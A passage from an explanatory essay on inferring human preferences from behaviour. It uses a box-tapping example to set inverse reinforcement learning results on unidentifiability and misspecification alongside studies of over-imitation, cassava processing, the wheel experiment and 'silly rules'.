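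|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 | Tap until the last step, then open |
| 90% | 2.2 | Tap until the last step, then open |
| 68% | 0 | Open at once |
| 50% | −1.8 | Open at once |
| 0% | −6.8 | Open at once |

In the last row, she hates tapping and does it only because she is sure the box won't open otherwise. All five rows fit equally well, and more records of the same kind wouldn't rule any of them out. A thousand demonstrations with 900 taps would only give a better estimate of how often she taps. Researchers in this field would call the value of the tap unidentifiable.

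A third explanation is that the demonstrator follows a rule, "tap first", and forgets it one time in ten. This gives her actions the same likelihood as the pleasure and belief explanations. It implies nothing about what she values, so a machine would have to find out whether the rule applies to machines. The belief explanation is close to psychologists' account of over-imitation as mistaken causal learning, and the rule explanation is close to their norm account. Psychologists can't distinguish these accounts just by counting how many children copy the tap, which is why some of them asked children what the step was for or had a puppet leave it out.

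A good fit doesn't show that the program's assumption about the demonstrator is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if a person has at least some chance of taking every action, there is always a reward function that explains her behaviour perfectly under the maximum-entropy model. If she doesn't choose in the way the model assumes, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be hers. Because the model assumes mistakes are random, it can treat one missed tap as noise, but it treats a mistake she makes nine times as something she wants.

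Inferring the demonstrator's beliefs about the world is no easier than inferring her goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's behaviour determines its world model, its internal account of what causes what. Several world models can fit the same behaviour, so the paper examines which actions the agent might take in a changed environment under any of them. In the box example, an observer who has seen only the ten records can't tell whether the demonstrator would still tap if somebody took the door off.

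### Whether simplicity can break the tie

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this method will not separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns her goals into behaviour, including her biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. The demonstrator might therefore want the box to stay shut and be very bad at getting what she wants. It follows from an earlier theorem that a machine with no further assumptions can't avoid a large shortfall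 by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, it will fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward function she might have.

Nobody would take most of these pairs seriously, and a preference for simplicity seems a natural way to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They then list three absurd pairs that are always about as short as any pair can be:

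- a planner that follows the observed behaviour whatever the goal, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes whatever pays most at the next step, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does;
- a planner that takes whatever pays least, with the second reward function turned upside down.

Any program that contains a person's goals and planner can also generate her behaviour, and a few more symbols turn it into one of these three absurd pairs. These pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest pair. The first resembles the demonstrator who follows a rule, and the second resembles the one who enjoys tapping for its own sake.

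Finally, they argue that the right pair is much longer than these, though they admit that they can't prove this and offer reasons instead. A sensible account of a person has to specify which of her choices are errors and how large the errors are. In one well-known experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what the buyers really wanted would have to include details of this kind, and a record of their purchases contains none of them. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them. And philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour without finding one.

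A critic can reply that the length of the right pair matters only in comparison with the shortest program that produces the same behaviour. Human behaviour is extremely complicated, and the shortest way to generate it may well be to write down what people want and how they pursue it. The right pair would then be the simplest, and the absurd pairs would be slightly longer because they have to contain it to reproduce the behaviour. An argument like the one being criticised would also seem to cause trouble for physics. Someone could "explain" the universe with an empty beginning and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but physicists don't regard this as a serious rival to their theories.

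The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because physicists mainly want predictions. All the pairs predict the demonstrator's behaviour equally well, and the difficulty appears only when a machine takes the reward function from one pair and pursues it by other means. The reply about length is stronger, and it leaves this part of the argument as a plausible conjecture that depends on whether there is a short way to calculate a person's errors from her behaviour.

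The reply leaves one part of the argument unanswered. If a planner and a reward function produce some behaviour, a planner that seeks the worst outcome under the reversed reward function produces it too. The second pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs. A strict preference for brevity might still favour the first, but only by a narrow margin that depends on the programming language, which is a poor basis for a machine to choose between a person's goals and their exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann also give an everyday example, in which Alice holds strong cards at poker and calls Bob's bet. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want his money and think that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win a big pot and judge from his confidence that his hand is better.

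People can guess one another's goals, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and say nobody could learn them from observation alone. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help with the box, since each explanation of the taps needs just one fitted number (a value of 3.2, a belief of 68 percent or a rule kept nine times in ten). To choose between them, a program needs a normative assumption or another kind of evidence, such as what the demonstrator does after she learns that the tap is useless.

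### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

Engineers usually pick a single model of how people choose actions, most often noisy rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often. This model is never exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the model's errors grow.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this with simulated people in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. A program that was given a simulated person's kind of irrationality could often infer the reward well, and some kinds even improved the inference. A program that assumed noisy rationality for everyone did much worse, and the damage from this wrong assumption was far larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't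 see a better one further away. The program that assumes noisy rationality infers that she values the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a learner that assumes noisy rationality is fairly tolerant of a demonstrator's errors. It will still find a reward function with the right best policy if, in every situation, the demonstrator chooses the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of her other choices. The method can therefore cope with someone who is clumsy or absent-minded, but not with someone who taps by mistake nine times out of ten. A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error at all. None of the standard models tolerates a mistake about what actions cause, including cases where the demonstrator holds a false belief that the learner doesn't know about.

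These results concerned only whether the inferred reward had exactly the right best policy. At the time, the two researchers presumed that an almost correct account of what actions cause would give an almost correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then showed that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the mistake about what actions cause, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same holds for a mistake about how much the person discounts future rewards, which is worrying because published estimates of that discounting vary a good deal.

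A small error in a program's model of the world can leave it unable to rule out badly wrong rewards. Suppose the program assumes that a door jams once in 1,000 pulls, when it really jams twice. A reward function might give 999 points whenever the door jams and take away 1 point whenever it opens. At the assumed rate, these average to zero, so adding them to the demonstrator's reward changes none of the choices the program expects her to make, and the program can't rule them out. At the true rate, they add an average of 1 point per pull. If both amounts were 1,000 times larger, they would still cancel at the assumed rate, but the error would be 1,000 points per pull.

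Few people would want a door to jam, so this worst case is probably unusual. Skalse and Abate say that their negative results might not hold if designers limit the program to a set of reward functions that includes the true one. They also call their measure of distance strict.

They also show that even when the program is right about what actions cause, a slight difference between the demonstrator's observed behaviour and the model's predictions can make the inferred reward very different from hers. For example, a nearly indifferent person who taps 49 times in 100 appears to slightly prefer not tapping, while one who taps 51 times appears to slightly prefer tapping. A machine maximizing the first person's inferred reward would never tap, and one maximizing the second's would tap until time ran out. With only ten records, someone equally likely to tap or not will tap at least six times in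 over a third of cases.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that one can construct a small bias in behaviour that causes an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so better models of people should lead to better inferences. They checked this in control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that some of these assumptions are hard to interpret, and that it is usually false that a single reward function fits the data best, which is one of the assumptions.

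In the running example, as Hong and Bhatia would expect, each percentage point of error about the demonstrator's belief changes the inferred value of a tap by 0.1. But a proportionate error in the reward can lead to a completely different plan. If she gives an untapped box a 68 percent chance of opening and the program assumes more than 78 percent, the tap appears to have a positive net value, and the machine will tap for as long as it can.

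A mistake about how random a person's choices are is much less serious, because it only multiplies the reward function by a constant, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to people who are slightly wrong about the aim of a task. If one reward function close to the true one explains what the expert does in every environment, a machine using the learned reward will do about as well as the expert in new environments. A superstition doesn't usually meet that condition. Someone who taps this kind of box because she thinks the door sticks won't tap a cupboard or a fridge, so no single reward for tapping explains what she does with all of them. If she did tap everything, the result would guarantee only that the machine does about as well as she does.

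## Telling a mistaken belief from a real preference

Most people who get vaccinated want to avoid an illness and take no pleasure in the injection. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning can miss this. A program that observes Miriam choosing a vaccine might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. Miriam is right about what vaccines do, so a program that books her next one does her no harm. If her belief were false, the program's mistake would lead it to provide something that neither pleased nor helped her.

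The tap on the box raises the same problem. The ten records fit both someone who believes an untapped box has only a 68 percent chance of opening and someone who knows the box always opens but enjoys each tap. To tell them apart, a researcher needs an extra assumption or a different kind of evidence.

### Estimating beliefs and goals together

One approach is to estimate the demonstrator's believed dynamics, meaning what she thinks each action will cause, along with her reward function. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that models many possible people, each with different tastes, beliefs, impatience and tendency to make random errors. The program uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each possible person is, given the route somebody took.

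In one example, a figure on a map takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. She may have wanted to avoid a doughnut shop that would have tempted her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on the way without knowing that it was closed. Her route suggests that she loves noodles if she was sure the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence of whether she likes them if she knew it was closed. The program therefore reports pairs of beliefs and tastes that fit together, and can't choose between them without more information.

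Evans and colleagues also asked 71 people to explain one of two such routes in their own words. For each route, the program's three most likely kinds of explanation matched people's. This shows that the program's guesses resemble people's, but not that they are right, because the figures on the map had no real preferences to discover. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement.

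*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) stated the full problem as finding the agent's reward function, her beliefs about what actions cause, and what they really cause. But Reddy, Dragan and Levine say in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) that the earlier paper's experiments required the beliefs to match reality. To allow for false beliefs, Reddy and colleagues split the problem into two steps. They first observe a person on tasks where her goal is known, and look for beliefs under which her actions would make sense. They then assume that she has the same beliefs on a new task and infer what she wants there. For example, a tennis player who keeps hitting the ball into the net presumably wants it to go over, so her shots are evidence of how she thinks the ball will fly.

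A single known task isn't enough for the first step, because a program can explain anything a person does to reach a target by supposing she thinks every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different targets. In some tests they also assumed that she expects each action to have an effect that some available action really could have.

In tests, simulated people with very inaccurate beliefs moved around a grid. The two-step method inferred their rewards accurately, while a standard program that assumed their beliefs were correct inferred the wrong rewards. A program that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

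Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The program used the beliefs it inferred from their play to replace each key press with the action most likely to have the effect the player expected. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results are good evidence that the program's inferences about the players' beliefs were at least partly right. But the study didn't test whether the program could infer an unknown goal from a real person's mistakes, and the models of belief were small, with at most seven adjustable numbers.

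The method would be harder to apply to the tap, because it requires a task where the researcher already knows everything the demonstrator wants. If she enjoys tapping, she will enjoy it on that task too, and a researcher who assumes she wants only the prize will attribute her taps to a false belief. Assuming that the goal is known is much safer in Lunar Lander, since few players want to crash.

Once a researcher knows people's beliefs, it is easier to work out what they value. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies people who judge an AI system's behaviour from incomplete observations. It shows that if everything else that shapes their feedback is known, including their beliefs, the feedback reveals their values up to an ambiguity that can be stated exactly. In some cases the ambiguity disappears, as it does for the tap.

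Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a demonstrator's beliefs and rewards at the same time. They note that without some restriction, a high reward can't be distinguished from the demonstrator's unrealistic optimism about what her actions will achieve. They therefore use a prior that favours beliefs consistent with what happened in the recordings. A parameter, λ, sets the prior's strength, and they say the prior reduces the ambiguity "to some extent".

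In the box example, the prior favours the valuer. The tenth demonstration, in which the untapped box opened, is the only recorded event that bears on the disputed belief. The prior multiplies each explanation's probability by q^λ, where q is how likely the demonstrator in that explanation thinks an untapped box is to open. The valuer's q is 1 and the believer's is 0.68, so the valuer has an advantage of about 1.5 to 1 when λ is 1 and 47 to 1 when λ is 10. The method picks the single most probable explanation, so it will choose the valuer at any λ above zero.

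Wei and colleagues report that their programs controlled simulated bodies better than the best existing methods of the same type. They found that assuming the expert's beliefs were accurate made the learned behaviour more robust, because the program then planned for the worst case wherever the recordings gave it no information. The assumption makes sense when the demonstrator is an expert and the aim is good performance, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether a demonstrator is superstitious, because it largely rules that out in advance.

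A false belief that barely changes what someone does should cause little error in the inferred reward. When Hong and Bhatia simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, small changes in behaviour led to only small errors. The belief about the tap causes a much larger error because it raises the rate of tapping from 27 percent to 90 percent in the running model.

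### Changing what the demonstrator knows

That difference suggests a direct test, in which we show the demonstrator that the box opens without a tap and see what she does next. A believer who is convinced will tap only 27 percent of the time, while a valuer, who already knew how the box worked, will go on tapping 90 percent of the time.

After this lesson, a valuer is about 3.3 times as likely as a believer to tap again (0.90 / 0.27). If the two explanations seemed equally probable before, one tap favours the valuer by 3.3 to 1, and four taps in a row by about 125 to 1. Opening the box without a tap is stronger evidence than a single tap, and favours the believer by about 7.3 to 1. A few demonstrations after the lesson can therefore distinguish the two explanations, although a thousand before it could not.

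The test works this well only if the lesson convinces her completely. Suppose she thinks there is a 36 percent chance that the tap is irrelevant and a 64 percent chance that an untapped box opens only half the time. She then gives an untapped box a 68 percent chance of opening. After she sees one untapped box open, she will still tap about 80 percent of the time. This falls to 48 percent after three openings and 32 percent after five. A researcher who showed her one opening and expected her to stop would wrongly conclude that she liked tapping.

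A demonstrator who likes tapping the box might also stop out of politeness, because she may take it as a request to stop if someone pointedly opens the box in front of her without tapping it. Results from groups are harder still to interpret. When Schleihauf and Hoehl showed children the short way to open a box, the average number of useless steps fell by a little over 40 percent. Some children may have stopped completely while others carried on, or all of them may have become a little less sure. A demonstrator who taps because of a rule or a habit will also keep tapping after seeing the short way, so continued tapping can rule out a mistaken belief but can't show that she enjoys the tap.

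People also learn without being taught, and their behaviour changes as they do. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what somebody wants while she is still learning to get it. In one version they assume only that she has "no regret", which means that the gap between her average loss and that of the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero. In another, they assume that her choices gradually approach those of a noisy but well-informed person. They prove that some inference methods work under these assumptions and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

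Neither assumption fits a lasting superstition. A believer who always taps loses a point every time, so her average loss never shrinks. A program that assumes she is learning will eventually infer that she likes tapping. But people can keep up a useless action for a long time if they never try leaving it out, as in Catania and Cutts's two-button experiment.

### Comparing settings and people

A researcher who can't change what the demonstrator knows may be able to change the situation instead. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that watching the expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve ambiguity about the reward. To reduce the number of demonstrations needed, the paper develops a method for choosing the environments, with guarantees on how many demonstrations it will need. The standard form of this problem assumes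 that the expert knows how each environment works, so the result doesn't directly cover false beliefs. The same idea can still help with the box if the researcher picks changes that would make a demonstrator who wrongly thinks a step is necessary act differently from one who values the step itself.

Changing the size of the prize separates a mistaken belief from a real preference. A believer taps to protect the prize, so a tap is worth 32 percent of the prize to her, minus the 1 point she loses by tapping. If the prize falls from 10 to 3, tapping is no longer quite worth it, and she taps 49 percent of the time. A valuer enjoys tapping just as much when the prize is smaller. Increasing the points lost by tapping doesn't separate the two, because it lowers the value of a tap equally for both. But it might reveal a rule-follower, who always means to tap and forgets one time in ten.

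| Situation | Believer taps | Valuer taps | Rule-follower taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original box (prize 10, tap costs 1) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After she is sure the box opens untapped | 27% | 90% | 90% |
| Prize worth 3 | 49% | 90% | 90% |
| Prize worth 20 | Over 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Tap costs 3 | 55% | 55% | 90% |

These figures assume that people are equally careless whatever the stakes, and that a rule-follower sticks to her rule no matter how burdensome it is. Neither assumption is quite true. The prize test also fails if the supposed benefit of the tap is unrelated to the prize. Someone who thinks tapping a box prevents bad luck next week will tap just as often when the box is nearly empty, so she will look exactly like a valuer.

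Another option is to compare people who have seen inside the box with people who haven't. If the first group doesn't tap it and the second does, the tap probably comes from a belief about the mechanism. This assumes that the two groups want the same things, but the people who know the mechanism might be engineers in a hurry who skip a tap they would otherwise enjoy.

The comparison fails if everybody shares the superstition, however many people the researcher studies. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. If most drivers in a city wrongly thought a back road was quick, such a system could infer that they liked the road. The prize test could still expose a shared superstition about the prize.

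People face the same problem when they choose whom to copy. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) had 150 adults collect coloured gems on a grid, with each colour worth a different number of points. Participants first watched two computer-controlled figures choose gems, one with the same scoring as the participant and one with different scoring. When participants could no longer see where the gems were, 63 of 72 followed the path of the figure with the same scoring. Most also followed it when all of the gems were new and of unknown value (50 of 72 on one level and 55 on the next).

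A separate group of 78 had to choose between two unfamiliar figures, having seen only that each made the same choices as a figure they already knew. On the first level, 52 of them followed the figure that probably shared their scoring, but on the second only 41 did, about what chance would produce. Taylor-Davies and colleagues think that some participants were exploring by then. In their written explanations, 53 participants mentioned choosing at random, which suggests that many had not understood the task or weren't trying.

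Copying people with similar goals is a good way to find out what is worth having, but it doesn't protect the learner from their mistakes. Someone who shares the learner's goals but wrongly believes that tapping the box helps would still teach her to tap it. In this experiment, every figure took the best possible route to the gem it wanted, so none had a false belief to pass on. Taylor-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought both figures wanted the same gems and that one was better at getting them, although the instructions ruled this out. If so, the participants mistook a difference in tastes for a difference in ability, which is close to the confusion that makes the tap hard to explain.

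### When the demonstrator is teaching

People also take extra steps when they want a learner to notice something. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that they first presented in 2016, modelled how this changes a demonstration. Their teacher imagines an observer who is trying to infer the goal, and chooses demonstrations in proportion to

P(observer infers the right goal | demonstration)^α

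where a larger α means a teacher who sticks more closely to the clearest demonstration. For example, someone teaching the idea of an even number could give 2, 2 and 2, but 2, 18 and 202 would be better, because the first set might suggest that only 2 counts.

In one of their experiments, 58 adults crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. They knew which colours were safe and which lost them points. Half simply did the task, while the others knew that another person would watch their route and then use it to work out how to cross a new grid. People who simply did the task mostly took efficient routes. The demonstrators wandered over several safe colours and sometimes looped. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others.

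These loops are non-functional steps, since they bring nobody closer to the goal. But they helped a standard reward-inference program with no model of teaching, which learned the true values better from the people who were showing. This result depends partly on Ho and colleagues' decision to let the program give a positive value only to the goal's colour. Without this limit, it might have inferred that people liked walking over certain colours, just as a program can infer that the demonstrator likes tapping.

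A program could instead assume that the demonstrator is teaching and interpret her actions accordingly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A robot watches a person to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking somewhere uses it half the time, while a teacher always uses it. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for allowed and forbidden, and the person stays on the pavement, a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour will put the chance that the grass is forbidden at two in three, while one that assumes teaching will be certain of it. When the grass is allowed and the person isn't teaching, the robot that assumes teaching will therefore be certain, half the time, that the grass is forbidden.

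Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a robot share the same aim, a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary demonstrator does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary demonstrator for a teacher. With an ordinary demonstrator, a robot that expects ordinary behaviour does as well as possible, so it does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching. If the demonstrator then starts to teach in a way that suits the robot that expects ordinary behaviour, its results can only improve or stay the same. The proof assumes that the teacher's changes help the robot, which a clumsy teacher's might not.

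They also tested both robots on the tile data that Ho and colleagues had collected. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were simply doing the task. It also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people vary, since the model of teaching was the better description of only 70 percent of those asked to teach. But Milli and Dragan found in simulations that this variation was too small to explain the whole result.

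Watching how someone teaches could still help show why she taps the box. If she believes the tap helps to open it, she should make sure that the learner sees the tap, since she thinks the learner will need it. If she just enjoys tapping, she has less reason to include it, because the learner may not share her pleasure. Someone who taps when alone but not when teaching therefore probably doesn't think that the tap works. The tile experiment can't confirm this, because its participants had no false beliefs. The test also can't distinguish someone who believes the tap works from someone who wants to pass on a custom. A program that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching will treat a habitual tap as part of the lesson, much as preschoolers did when a teacher showed them an unnecessary action.

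### Asking the demonstrator

The simplest test is to ask the child whether the tap is necessary. Suppose nine in ten children who believe it is necessary would say yes, but only one in ten of those who value the tap for its own sake. A yes would then be nine times as likely from a child with the mistaken belief, which makes it stronger evidence than a single tap after the lesson. Asking is also much easier than arranging boxes with different prizes.

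When a demonstrator explains why she taps a box before opening it, her answer is evidence about what she believes rather than how the box works. She may sincerely say that the door won't open without a tap, and a machine that takes this as fact will adopt her mistaken belief. The machine should instead infer that she taps because she wants the door open, and that it can leave out the tap if she is wrong.

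Someone who taps the box to follow a rule may also call the tap necessary, so it is better to ask her what would happen if she didn't tap. Someone who believes the tap helps open the box would say that the box might stay shut. A rule-follower would say that not tapping would be rude, and someone who values the tap for its own sake would say that nothing would happen but she would miss it. Someone who taps out of habit may not have noticed that she does it.

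Kenward and his co-authors found that many preschoolers couldn't give a useful answer. Reddy and colleagues suggest that their method could one day estimate young children's ideas about physics without asking the children to explain them. With adults, a researcher can check the answer against their behavior. If a demonstrator says the box won't open without a tap, then watches five untapped boxes open and still taps every time, she either doubts what she saw or has a reason for tapping that she didn't mention.

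## Which unexplained steps a machine should keep

Asking a demonstrator about a step helps only if she knows the answer. Some steps serve an important purpose that the people who perform them can't explain, and a machine that dropped every unexplained step would drop these too.

### Steps that work without an explanation

*Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that more than 600 million people depend on bitter cassava, a root whose natural toxins can kill at high doses. Damage to the plant releases cyanide, which defends it against animals and insects, according to *Konzo*, a review of the disease that cassava cyanide can cause. Cooks make the root safe by soaking and drying it for days. Soaking for more than 72 hours removes about 90 percent of the compounds that release cyanide, according to *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*.

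The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the preparation of cassava as an example of know-how that survives without understanding. As *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* summarises his account, people pass the method down the generations although they clearly don't know the reasons for various steps.

A cook who left out some of the soaking would have trouble discovering her mistake. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) describes konzo as an irreversible paralysis of the legs that mainly strikes children and young women. It follows a large intake of cyanide combined with malnutrition, so a well-fed family might soak its cassava too briefly for years without anyone developing konzo. Children in affected areas can also suffer cognitive harm without developing konzo, and few cooks would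 trace that to the soaking. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* reports that people in these villages in the Democratic Republic of the Congo generally soaked cassava for only two days. The short soak may not be the whole cause of their konzo, since they were also poor and badly nourished.

Tradition can also include more than the result requires. On Idjwi, an island in eastern Congo, the customary cassava process takes 10 to 14 days. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* measured cyanide levels during this process. The level in bitter roots fell from 200 parts per million to the safety threshold on the fourth day and was undetectable by the sixth. The second week may still matter, although on these figures it looks as useless as the tap on the box. The study tested only one or two samples of each variety, and cassava produces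 far more cyanide-releasing compounds in a drought. The extra days may also do something unrelated to cyanide, such as making the roots easier to store.

A clone trained on these cooks would keep all 14 days, but a program that inferred only that they wanted a soft, filling meal might stop after one day.

### The wheel experiment and its critics

Cassava shows that people can keep a useful method without understanding it. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can also improve a method they don't understand. French students tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre track by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. The students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two settings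 and speeds.

The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, and the fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their tries, the students predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The first generation got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5. Guessing among the three possible answers would have averaged about 3.3.

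In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. Speed improved at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and how high its centre of mass starts. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those whose theory covered one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, so they learned more about that factor and less about the other.

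So a machine shouldn't treat a craftsman's silence, or his bad explanation, as evidence that a step does nothing. But the wheel experiment is weak evidence about any particular step. Each student got an exact speed after every try, which made it easy to keep good settings and abandon bad ones, while cassava cooks get no such measurement. Even with exact speeds, students could have passed down a setting that made no difference along with the useful ones.

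Others doubt that the students understood as little as their answers suggest. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin points out that imperfect understanding is not the same as none, and that the students avoided settings that would obviously have slowed the wheel. Another laboratory, led by François Osiurak, partly repeated the experiment and concluded that individual technical reasoning matters. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. They confirmed the improvement in speed, but argue that the experiment can't show what people were thinking because it records only what they do.

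The best evidence from real craftsmen comes from Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood, though Boyd had also worked on the wheel experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), they interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77 among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the inside of the bow. The bow-makers understood only some of the mechanical trade-offs, and older men did no better than younger ones. Some of the bow-makers' design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance.

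A machine that learned to make bows from these men would therefore be shown some steps they could explain correctly, some that worked for reasons they didn't know, and some that had nothing to do with shooting.

### Copying everything and correcting later

A learner in this position could copy every step at first and drop the useless ones with experience. Andrew Whiten and his co-authors proposed in 2005 that children do this, and called it "copy-all, refine later". According to *Social Learning in the Real-World*, a child who copies everything will pick up a few mistaken ideas about causes, and experience will correct them.

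There is much better evidence that people copy unnecessary steps than that they later drop them. The zoo study couldn't test whether visitors drop them, because the researchers approached each visitor as soon as they had got the note out of the box. Horner and Whiten's children were still using the useless hole on their second box. The children in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* copied less after somebody showed them a shorter way, but they didn't find it for themselves.

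Practice alone can't remove a harmless step, just as it can't remove a superstition, because somebody has to try leaving it out. Students in the wheel experiments did this constantly, since their task was to find something better. Högberg and colleagues note that in all three versions a new student's first try was often a little slower than the previous student's last, as if people preferred to explore before relying on what they inherited.

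A step is also harder to correct when the reason for it is lost as people pass it on. In one study in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, people passed a message along a chain. The first message said that invented beings called Glerks didn't like eating purple berries because they found them icky. With each generation, more people gave only an instruction and fewer gave the reason. Later participants were also more likely to call the berries forbidden, and even unsafe, which the first message didn't say.

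The same could happen with robots that learn from other robots. If the first robot taps because its owner thinks the lid sticks, and the second learns only that boxes need tapping, the second can't know that a new lid makes the tap unnecessary. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that knowing why a technique works also lets someone adapt it when the materials or surroundings change, while a mimic succeeds only as long as they stay the same. A cook who knew about cyanide would soak her cassava longer in a drought. A designer who lets a machine copy first and correct later should therefore have it store each step with any reason the demonstrator gave, marked as the demonstrator's belief.

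### Steps that matter only as rules

A machine should keep some steps even though they have no hidden physical function. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield imagine an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Ethnographers found that Awá men spend four or more hours a day on their arrows. The men smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun.

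A system that inferred an arrow's purpose might skip the smoke and the surplus, but the Awá treat these practices as rules. One man makes much longer arrows than the others do and uses brightly coloured feathers, which the Awá associate with spirits and ancestors. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "important" if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and "silly" if it doesn't, as with a dress code. They argue that silly rules can help a group by showing its members whether people still enforce rules in general.

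In their model, members of a group meet in pairs, and in each meeting an outsider may break a rule at the expense of one member while the other looks on. The outsider complies only if the onlooker punishes violations. Under an important rule, the threatened member gains 1 if the onlooker is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule she neither gains nor loses, but she still learns whether the onlooker is a punisher. Punishers give up a small amount of their payoff in each meeting to signal that they punish. Belonging to the group is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers. Nobody knows the share of punishers, so members estimate it from experience and leave if it seems too low.

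The researchers simulated groups of 100, with 1,000 groups for each setting:

- When 60 percent of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, silly rules only added costs. If signalling cost 0.02 per meeting, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed.
- When the share was still 60 percent but members had become unsure of it, silly rules helped, provided that signalling was cheap. With nine meetings in ten about silly rules, around 75 percent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Where silly rules were rarer, the groups that survived lost most of their members first.
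- When the true share was 40 percent, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

The result depends on the assumption that members punish either every kind of violation or none. If the people who scold a neighbour about her hat tend to ignore theft, watching them enforce dress codes reveals little about whether they will protect property.

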